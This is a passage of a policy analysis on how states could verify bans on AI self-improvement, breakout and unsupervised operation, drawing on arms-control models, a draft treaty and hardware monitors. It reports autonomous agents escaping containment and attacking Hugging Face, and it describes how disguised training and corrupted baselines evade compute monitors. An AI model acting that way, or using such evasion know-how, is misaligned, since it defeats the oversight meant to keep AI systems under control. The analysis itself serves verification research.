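Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds within a given period with probability *λ*, bringing a gain *G*. If it fails, the watching state still detects it with probability *τ*. The watching state can offer a reward for compliance worth at most *S*, and withdraws it if it discovers the cheating or the attempt succeeds. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the first state keeps its promise if

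(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward a state should expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it should expect to gain. With invented values of 5 for *k*, 500 for *G* and 100 for *S*, a 10% chance of success means that the watching state must detect at least 39% of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, it must detect about 94%. Rules therefore need much closer monitoring when they cover technologies that let a state gain quickly by cheating.

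A country can also safely allow only so much monitoring. Inspectors may learn where it is weak, and beyond some point the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if deterring cheating requires no more monitoring than is safe to allow.

In Iraq, weapons inspections could also expose Saddam Hussein's personal security. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded access to sites that included his palaces and the office that guarded him. There was good reason to inspect that office, because it had also hidden Iraq's weapons programmes. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even after it had suspended the programmes, and the United States took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

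The INF negotiators found a way to verify a ban while limiting what inspectors could learn. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. A later proposal gave inspectors access to one missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the monitoring was effective enough and did not expose too much. An equivalent for AI would have to show whether a model has the banned property without revealing how the model works.

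Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the 1970s missile talks, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that missiles and space rockets had come to look different. Both changes probably helped. For AI, the second explanation suggests that governments could make checking easier by requiring companies to keep AI research and customer services on separate computers, so that a violation would look less like ordinary business.

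### Where the AI properties fall

The table rates the main properties on the two scales, but replaces the line between military and civilian use with the line each ban would draw.

| What the ban covers | Can an outsider tell it from lawful AI? | How widespread is it? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Rarely, because the same agents write ordinary software | Concentrated in frontier companies | Nuclear technology |
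| The ability to hack or self-replicate | Rarely, because it grows with programming skill | Wherever people use capable models | Cyber weapons |
| The act of breaking into computers | Often, once the victim notices | Few lawful uses, though spies value it | Use of chemical weapons in battle |
| Operation without supervision | Rarely, because a user can switch modes in a moment | Common in software, rare elsewhere | Drones since 2006 |
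| Unbounded systems | Yes, because every frontier model is one | Throughout the economy | Motor vehicles |

Automated research looks like the most promising property to ban among those that governments would want to stop before any harm occurs. As with nuclear technology, inspectors would have few places to visit. Vaynman and Volpe report that West Germany worried in 1967 about Soviet inspectors stealing its nuclear industry's secrets, but also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow it was not building a bomb. AI companies have more to lose, because the methods an inspector would need to see are the ones their competitors most want. Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence suggests that companies would be reluctant to show those methods to a foreign government.

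Unbounded systems are easy to recognise, but only because the ban would cover every frontier model. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars. The great powers could not tell civilian vehicles from future military ones, so they could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. That ban would have been easy to verify, but it would have ruined their economies. A ban broad enough to need no fine distinctions is easier to verify, but it also prohibits the uses that a narrower ban would have allowed in order to persuade rivals to agree.

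### What missiles cannot show about software

Destroying a missile leaves a state with one fewer, but a state that deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy, which it can run on as many computers as it can supply. Small violations also matter more with models than with missiles. A dozen hidden missiles might have changed little between two superpowers with thousands of warheads, but one hidden copy of a model preserves the entire capability.

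Software also changes faster than missiles do. Engineers need years to extend a missile's range, and they usually have to test it in flight, where other countries can watch. O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to retrain dangerous knowledge into a small model took less than a day. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, states need much better detection when cheating is more likely to succeed quickly, so an inspection schedule that worked for missiles could be far too slow for AI. This is less of a problem for a ban on automated research, because frontier research takes large amounts of computing power over weeks or months, even if the results are easy to copy.

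Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, adds that governments own nuclear weapons whereas private companies build AI, and that far more money is at stake than in earlier bans. A state would therefore have to control its own companies before it could promise anything to another state. History may be too discouraging in one respect, because Scher, like Miotti, thinks that a country would gain nothing by building a superintelligence it could not control, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. A government that shared this view would have no reason to cheat, and under Coe and Vaynman's model, the ban would then need little or no monitoring. But a ban on agents that break into rivals' computers would still need inspections.

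## Checking whether a rival state keeps the ban

A government can learn a lot about a rival's AI industry without the rival's permission. It can photograph data centres and their power lines by satellite, trace chip buyers through sales records, and identify many of the researchers from published papers. But it can't tell from any of this what a computation is for, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI agents are repairing a hospital's booking system or redesigning the training program for the next model.

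A compute limit largely avoids this problem. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has and how fast they run can work out the most computation it could have done in a month. They cannot tell from this information whether a state is keeping a property ban.

### What counting chips can establish

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that uses both approaches. It would limit training by counting operations, and restrict dangerous research through legal prohibitions and several kinds of monitoring. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher and colleagues, 2026).

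The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Countries would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The table shows how long it would take hidden clusters of different sizes to reach the prohibited level, and how Scher and colleagues think other countries could find them.

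| Computing power, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Most useful ways to find the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, informants |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, informants |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, informants, inspections |
| 100 | About 4 months | Sales records, informants, inspections |
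| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, informants, watching the black market |

One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so 100,000 of them use as much as a city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Smaller clusters train more slowly, which gives inspectors more time, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a prohibited training run before a suspicion led to an inspection.

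The limit would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. A compute limit meant to last for decades also needs a way to check what researchers are working on.

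### The evidence each property leaves

To check a ban on the ability to break out, inspectors need the model itself. If a state hands it over, they can test it in an agreed environment, though such tests have limits. But the state could hand over a weaker model and keep using another. The draft treaty partly addresses this by letting its technical body demand copies of a model at several points during an approved training run. Inspectors could then compare the model they tested with one whose training they had watched. They would have no such copies of a model that a state had trained in secret or before the treaty.

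Under a ban on the act of breaking out, a victim who notices an intrusion still has to trace it to a state, which may blame criminals or deny involvement. If an agent escapes from its test environment but stays within its developer's own network, other countries may never find out.

Human oversight leaves logs and staffing records, so inspectors can check whether a company employs enough reviewers for the number of approvals in its logs. They could also ask reviewers to explain decisions they had supposedly made. A violator could still invent approvals, leave some agents out of the logs, or employ enough reviewers but let them approve everything without reading it, and none of this would be visible from outside the building.

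Automated AI research leaves more evidence because it involves several activities. Agents use computing power while they plan experiments, code histories record when each change was made and from which account, and supervisors can describe the work. In the earlier example of 200 overnight experiments, inspectors could ask who designed them and check whether that person was at work. A violator could attribute the agents' changes to employees, or hide the agents' computing time in a facility that supposedly serves customers. It would then have to keep the code histories, computing records, work schedules and interviews consistent. That is difficult in a large company but easier for a small, undeclared government team.

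Inspectors can easily recognise an unbounded system once they have access, but finding a hidden one is as hard as finding the computers it runs on.

### How the draft treaty would check research

The treaty restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Examples include training methods that greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across many sites, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

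These restrictions apply to research by people as well as by AI systems, so inspectors have less to prove than they would under a ban on automated research alone. A prohibited training method found in a laboratory would be evidence of a violation whoever had invented it. Under the narrower ban, inspectors would also have to show that an AI system had done the work, and the laboratory could claim that an employee did it.

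The wording also affects how easily inspectors can apply the ban. *Article VIII*, a version of the same provision on the superintelligence website If Anyone Builds It, covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient. Suppose a company develops a training method that halves the cost of running its chatbot. The website's version would clearly restrict this work. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to decide whether the work materially advances towards superintelligence, and the company would have a reasonable case that it doesn't. The broader rule is easier to apply but restricts much more research.

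American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. If many of them left for jobs they could not explain, a foreign intelligence service might well notice. Inspectors would also review the code for medium-sized training runs, which would be allowed to use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest prohibited research, although a careful violator would keep new methods out of the runs it declared.

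Scher and colleagues are much less confident about these measures than about counting chips. In an August 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban "a pretty tough part" and said he was unsure whether the methods would work. Tracking researchers helps only while people do most of the research. Once AI systems do most of it, inspectors must find out whether anyone is using existing models to develop new ones, which he considers a much harder problem.

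The treaty proposal makes the same distinction in its notes, which describe detecting the creation of a new AI system as much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. The notes treat the second problem as manageable for now, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance that research substantially. METR's estimate that AI has helped double Anthropic's rate of progress suggests that this is no longer true. A state that already has capable models could now run a secret research programme with fewer people, so tracking researchers would reveal less of it.

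This is strong evidence against the claim that property bans are easier to check. Scher and colleagues support both kinds of restriction, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of checking research. Their judgement is about research, so it is weaker evidence about the other properties. A test for the ability to break out could be simpler than monitoring research, but only if the state hands over the right model.

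### Inspectors and informants

Resident inspectors could check compliance with a property ban more closely than satellites or sensors could. Every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States has two resident inspectors, and Scher describes them walking around the plant, interviewing staff and reading daily logs. At an AI company, inspectors could follow an experiment from proposal to result and ask who made each decision. They would be especially useful for checking human oversight, since they could watch people approve actions instead of relying on records.

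The treaty allows continuous verification at declared chip sites, but foreign inspectors might have less physical access to sensitive ones, such as military data centres, where cameras and sensors could partly replace them. This would help protect military secrets, but inspectors would have the weakest evidence of what the chips are used for at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

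For undeclared sites, the treaty provides for challenge inspections, which one country can request when it suspects another. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect it, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. These searches might stop someone from removing a thousand chips, but they would not stop staff from deleting a model or altering the logs. The delay therefore matters more for a property ban than for a compute limit.

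A more serious weakness is that the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. As written, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires an Executive Council to approve these inspections by consensus, and the council's first members would be those two countries. Both could still use their intelligence services, but inspections would be least dependable in the two countries that matter most. The draft also normally allows no more than 20 inspections a year in any one country.

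Informants who took part in a project often know its purpose, which sensors cannot detect. The treaty would protect people who report violations, cancel contracts that forbid them to speak, offer asylum to them and their families, and treat retaliation against them as a violation. These protections might persuade an engineer to reveal that a customer-service data centre was secretly running research agents. They would help less if the engineer could not leave the country, and automation reduces the number of people who know enough to report anything. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but note that governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

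### Telling one computation from another

Much of the technical work on verification is about determining whether chips are training a model. In 2023, Shavit proposed monitoring computing power to check compliance with rules on large-scale training. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification for international agreements. Rahman and Tajdari tested one of those layers, the monitoring built into chips, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

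Rahman and Tajdari's system records nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without reading the data or the model. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari tested theirs against 20 kinds of disguised training. Their best classifier caught at least 90% of the training in 15 of them, but accuracy on the hardest cases ranged from 43% to 87%. The method also depends on hardware that stops the owner from falsifying the measurements.

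A meter outside the chips avoids that dependence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied meters that measure the power entering a whole facility. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between intense calculation and exchanging results about once a second, which gives their power use a regular rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training when the operator did not try to hide it, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation to get the same result.

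These figures come from a model of a data centre, not measurements of a real one. The meter detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can also set it off.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real hardware, though only one chip and a small model. He recorded the electrical current the chip drew during permitted work, then had a monitor raise an alarm whenever the current looked different, so the monitor needed no examples of forbidden work. It caught all 188 periods in which he alternated hidden training with permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

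The method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording omits one kind of lawful work, the monitor raises constant alarms, so the error is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can later run a known training job to test whether the monitor detects it, but Kimpson found that this test can also miss a corrupted recording.

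All three methods are designed to detect training, which suits a compute limit. Automated AI research mostly consists of running a finished model (inference) and then training other models in experiments. The monitors treat inference as lawful. They might notice the experiments, but an agent designing a better training method would look like one serving customers.

To check what an agent was working on, inspectors would need evidence closer to the content of its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, which would provide raw evidence of how people had used it. Inspectors would still have to check whether that use was lawful. Scher and colleagues suggest repeating a sample of declared computations on other machines to confirm that the operator described them honestly. To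 check compliance with a ban on automated research, somebody would then have to read the agents' instructions and results, which could expose customers' private data and the company's most valuable methods.

Secure chips could reduce the need for such access by producing reports on their work that their owners could not forge. Scher calls this the "gold standard", but considers current chips too insecure because a government that owns them has the time and expertise to tamper with them. The treaty proposal uses an estimate of two to five years to develop good protection against a state cheating secretly. A truthful report that recorded only the chip's calculations would still have the same problem as the meters, since an agent may do very similar calculations for a lawful project and a forbidden one.

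### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 workloads (separate computing jobs), 100 of which are forbidden. Their monitor flags 90% of the forbidden workloads and 5% of the lawful ones, or 90 forbidden and 495 lawful workloads. Only 90 of the 585 flagged workloads, about 15%, are forbidden, even though the monitor classifies nearly 95% of all workloads correctly.

The result depends heavily on how rare violations are and how often the monitor flags lawful work. The last two rows below use results from the studies of training, assuming 1 workload in 100 is forbidden.

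| Case | Forbidden workloads | Forbidden work flagged | Lawful work flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 in 100 | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Same monitor, rarer violations | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, no disguise | 1 in 100 | 98.9% | 3.06% | 25% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated, one day, best disguise | 1 in 100 | 87% | 0.1% | 90% |

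Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching a few more violations. The simulated facility meter catches a smaller share of violations than the monitor in the invented example, but nine out of ten of its flags are correct because it rarely flags lawful work. No comparable figures exist for a monitor that tries to distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary programming. Its false-alarm rate would probably be higher, since the two activities use the same models and much of the same code.

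False alarms also use up inspectors' time. If inspectors could investigate only 20 randomly chosen flags of the 585 in the first example, they would expect to find about three violations. That might be enough to expose a state that cheats regularly. But if the state ran only one forbidden workload among the 10,000, the monitor would still raise about 500 false alarms, and inspectors checking 20 flags would have roughly a 4% chance of finding the violation. Repeated cheating is therefore much easier to catch than a single secret project, but one project may be all a state needs if it produces a model the state can copy.

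Continuous monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem. Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of lawful work on one chip. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. Inspectors looking for a large training run could ignore isolated alarms, because such a run makes many chips behave alike. Ignoring them would be less safe when looking for research agents, which may run on only a few chips at a time.

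If a second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first test's, applying it to the 585 flags would leave 81 correct flags and about 25 false ones, so 77% would be correct. It would also wrongly clear nine more forbidden workloads. But the errors may not be independent, because a lawful program that looks like training on one power meter will probably look like training on another. Interviews or code histories would make a better second test because they rely on different evidence.

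### Making the purpose easier to see

States could make a ban on automated research easier to check by requiring capable agents and model training to run in separate facilities. They would also have to restrict and record the data passing between the two. Inspectors could then look for training in the agent facilities, using the existing monitors designed to detect it, and for agents in the training facilities. They would no longer have to decide why an agent was writing a particular piece of code.

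This arrangement would conflict with some ordinary training methods, such as reinforcement learning, which often requires a model to act as an agent during training. Companies would also lose programming assistants that work directly with their training systems, even where a person makes every important decision. The rule would therefore forbid much more than automated research, although companies could still sell the same agents to hospitals and banks.

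A state could still run agents and train models together in a facility hidden from inspectors. To find it, other countries would have to track chips, electricity and staff, as they would under a compute limit. A property ban between rival states would therefore need much of the same monitoring as a compute limit, plus a way to check how each state uses its declared computers.

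## Whether rival states and companies would accept the bans

A government with its own reasons to keep a ban needs less monitoring. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, because no one could control it and it would strip all states of their sovereignty. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states that do the same.

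Property bans seem easier for states to accept than capability limits, because a country would keep most of the profitable uses of AI. But they also cover systems that a government might expect to control well. People stayed in charge at Anthropic while its pace roughly doubled, and a government could see that as a large benefit with a manageable risk.

### When a rival would abstain

Suppose a rival state could develop a forbidden property in secret. It will abstain if

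*pL* + *ds* > *b*

Here *b* is what the rival would gain from the property. The property raises the chance that the rival loses control of its AI by *p*, and *L* is how much the rival would lose if that happened. Other countries detect the violation with probability *d* and then impose a penalty *s*. The left side is therefore the expected loss from breaking the ban, and the right side is the gain.

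States in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control also weigh detection and lost rewards against the gain from cheating, but the model has no term like *pL* for the danger a weapon poses to its owner. The claim that nobody benefits from uncontrollable AI depends entirely on that term.

Two cases with invented numbers show how much the answer can vary. The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes matter.

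**Breakout.** A government gains very little from a system that escapes its own laboratory, so let *b* be 1. If the expected loss, *pL*, is 5, the rival abstains even when *d* and *s* are zero, so other countries don't need inspections to make it comply.

Rivals might still want to inspect a government's competence, because the inequality describes what the government would choose, and breakouts can happen without anyone choosing them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, although OpenAI did not want them to.

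Whether a state would accept the ban also depends on its wording. An intelligence service would value an agent that can break into foreign networks, and much of the same skill would help the agent escape from a laboratory. If the ban covered the ability to escape and not just the act, *b* might be 20, and *ds* would have to exceed 15.

Self-improving AI could give a state a lead in every other use of AI by automating research, so suppose its benefit to a rival, *b*, is 50. If it adds a 10% chance of losing control (*p*) and the loss would be 200 (*L*), the expected loss, *pL*, is 20. The ban would then deter the rival only if the chance of detection times the penalty, *ds*, exceeds the remaining 30. With an even chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 60, which is more than the property is worth to the rival. If other countries could impose a penalty of only 40, they would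 need to detect more than three-quarters of violations. A penalty of 30 or less would fail even if they detected every violation.

### How beliefs about the danger change the result

Nobody can measure *p* for automated research, and governments will disagree about it. With the other numbers unchanged, a government that puts *p* above 25% would abstain without any deterrent, while one that puts it at 2% would need a deterrent almost as strong as if there were no danger.

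A government that expects others to cheat has more to gain from cheating, because it would fall behind if it complied. The last column of the table assumes that this raises *b* from 50 to 80.

| Belief about *p* | Expected loss, *pL* | *ds* needed if others comply | *ds* needed if others cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | More than 46 | More than 76 |
| 10% | 20 | More than 30 | More than 60 |
| 25% | 50 | Anything above 0 | More than 30 |
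| 50% | 100 | None | None |

With the same technology and inspections, a ban can therefore hold or collapse depending on what governments expect of each other. Suppose two governments both put *p* at 10% and both face an expected penalty of 40. Each will keep the ban if it trusts the other to, because deterring it then takes a penalty of only 30. If it expects the other to cheat, deterring it takes 60, so it will break the ban. Early inspections could be worth more than their detection rate suggests if they persuade both sides to expect compliance.

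Expecting a rival to cheat also affects *p*, because *p* includes only the risk that a government adds by its own violation. If a rival's secret project already has a 10% chance of ending in disaster for everyone, a second project with an independent 10% chance raises the total to 19%. The second government therefore adds nine percentage points of risk, only slightly less than the ten it would add if the rival had no such project.

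A more serious problem arises if the government believes that it would be more careful than its rival and that finishing first would stop the rival's project. If it thinks the rival's project has a 20% chance of disaster and its own has 10%, breaking the ban would seem to reduce the risk by ten points. *pL* becomes −20, and *ds* has to exceed 70 even if *b* is still 50. This government could agree with everything Browne writes about uncontrollable AI and still decide to race. Its reasoning depends on the assumption that winning would stop the other project, but a rival with its own computers and researchers could carry on.

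### What scientists and world leaders have called for

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on a set of red lines for AI, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Scientists can't commit their governments, but the agreement is evidence that people outside the West also worry about these properties. The exception for approved work also made the red line on copying and self-improvement easier to accept. A company whose managers approve its automated research might comply, however fast that research goes.

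The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, proposed the idea to governments. Its website lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the first signatories included senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they wanted international agreement by the end of 2026.

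In a press release, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to prohibit specific uses and behaviours and to enforce the prohibitions. They cited earlier agreements on biological weapons and human cloning. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward precedent for enforcement, because the Soviet Union continued its weapons programme under it. The call's breadth probably helped it attract support. It lists dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and leaves governments to agree on the actual bans. A government can agree that some lines should exist without giving anything up, until somebody proposes one that affects its own industry.

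Serving leaders have asked for less than these bans. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

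The world leaders who called for global oversight of frontier AI models agreed that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but they did not propose banning any property, and they did not mention self-improvement. Crossing their thresholds would lead to a meeting, which a country could attend without giving anything up. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding, and that the United States, China, Britain and France still did not sign it.

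Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president and one of the call's two initiators, thinks the absent powers could still join. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that he told Politico guardrails would serve the interests of both China and the United States. He would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN, but would accept one outside it so that nobody rejects the body merely for being a UN project. That flexibility may help with Washington's dislike of the UN, but it doesn't reduce the gain from automated research, which is the larger obstacle.

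The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, wanted the leaders to go further. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) urged countries to press companies to restrict recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. He also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

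Better hardware would raise *d* in the inequality, though for automated research it would have to do more than detect training. Governments can act on Brakel's first request before that hardware is ready, because they can pressure companies in their own territory without a treaty. That doesn't settle what rivals would do in the meantime.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump has rejected restraint in general terms. He told the United Nations in September that his government would only encourage superintelligence, and then said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said people had to be careful with it.

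Trump's administration now calls AI of every kind "super intelligence," so the US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers AI in general, not systems that exceed human ability specifically. The two governments have not fully agreed even on this term, and a treaty on self-improvement would require them to agree on much harder definitions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

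The talks began in September under Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. They agreed to create a channel for reporting major AI incidents, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed the channel at their summit later that month, and officials then scheduled the next round for 27 November.

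Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He did not announce a ban, but shared testing methods could make one more likely. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same tests and found the same dangerous behaviour, their governments would have less reason to disagree about *p*.

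An incident channel could do something similar for *d*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger for a report would be an autonomous agent entering computer systems in the US or China without permission. The two governments would then have a diplomatic procedure for handling breakouts like those in July. But Triolo added that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a report.

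The closest the United States and China have come to a property ban concerns weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This restricts one use of AI and leaves both armies free to develop it for everything else.

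Trump agreed to this narrow ban in the same week that he rejected global regulation, which is some support for the claim that rivals accept narrow bans more readily than broad ones. In terms of the inequality, the reason may be that a head of government has good reason to fear a machine that can start a war, so *pL* is high, and gives up little by reserving the final decision for a person. Doing so does give up some speed, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

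The understanding is a very weak commitment, though. VOA reports that neither side included it in a written statement. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and once of major operations, and the second version would leave many more decisions to machines. A commander might comply by approving a machine's recommendation in three seconds. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

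Xi's own recorded words are more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This suggests that Beijing does not put *p* at zero, but it doesn't show whether Beijing puts it at 2% or 25%. On the illustrative numbers, that difference decides whether a ban on self-improvement needs strong enforcement or hardly any.

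Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, doubts that the United States and China will go much further. He said at a panel discussion that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A close race makes *b* large for both countries, because the one behind might overtake with a single breakthrough and the one ahead might lose its lead by pausing.

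### Khanna's treaty

Ro Khanna, who planned the temporary American ban on recursive AI, has proposed a treaty in which the United States and China would ban recursive self-improvement outright and monitor their leading laboratories. A working group of technologists from both countries would prepare the treaty. According to the news agency IANS, Khanna told NBC that China would have reason to agree because it doesn't want to lose control of AI models either and, as a more closed society, has more to fear from systems that improve themselves.

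Khanna may be right that a government which depends on controlling information would suffer more from losing control of its AI, which would make *L* larger for Beijing. But he offered no evidence that Chinese leaders see it this way. A government with tight control of its companies might also feel more confident that it could contain the danger, which would make *p* smaller.

Khanna's definition of the property helps more. He described AI that trains itself and no longer depends on people, and said that nobody can build it yet. Under that definition, neither country would have to give up anything its companies do today, so the treaty would be much easier to accept than a ban on AI playing a major role in research. The ban on blinding lasers was also easier to accept because the weapons were at an early stage.

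The treaty that demands less of each country would achieve less at first, because acceleration like Anthropic's would remain lawful in both. It also becomes harder to accept with time, because once a company in either country can build a system the treaty would ban, that country's government will know what it is being asked to give up.

### What the companies say

Frontier companies have been more willing than Trump to discuss restraint, provided their competitors are restrained too. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to The Online Citizen's *Anthropic urges global AI pause* (2026). The company thinks a pause would work only if leading developers in several countries, above all the United States and China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had. It warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile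 silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

That claim implies that *b* is large and *d* is small, the worst combination for a ban. It also makes Anthropic's support hard to test, because a company can endorse a verified global pause and carry on as before while nobody can verify one. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successors is better evidence of sincerity, because the company accepts the delay whatever its competitors do.

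In July 2026, employees of several leading companies published a joint statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, among the signatories. Research leaders at two of these companies were thus willing to say publicly that automated AI development may need to be slowed.

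The signatories did not offer to slow down themselves, and Fortune (2026) notes that they asked no company to do so at the time. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the agreement was striking in an industry with so many bitter rivalries. The agreement is less surprising if each signatory expects the tools to apply to everyone, since a limit that binds all of them leaves their relative positions much the same.

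By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for a slower pace, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He opposed a "handover" of society to AI and wanted researchers to leave the "default path". These statements show that companies with a great deal to gain also take the danger seriously, at least in public, but that is not the same as accepting a ban on a particular property.

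Not everyone in the industry believes these warnings. The Online Citizen reports that critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating catastrophic risks in a way that could slow its competitors. If Chinese officials also think American warnings are a commercial tactic, the warnings give them no reason to raise their own estimate of *p*.

A company's calculation also differs from a state's, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, while a loss of control could harm everybody. If *L* is 200 for a country but only 100 for a company in it, with *b* at 50 and *p* at 10%, the expected penalty has to exceed 40 to stop the company, compared with 30 for the state. Governments can make up that difference much more easily at home than abroad. They can send inspectors without asking permission, and both bills of 2026 would let courts imprison executives. If Washington and Beijing accepted a ban,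 their companies would probably have to as well.

### Giving states a reason to join

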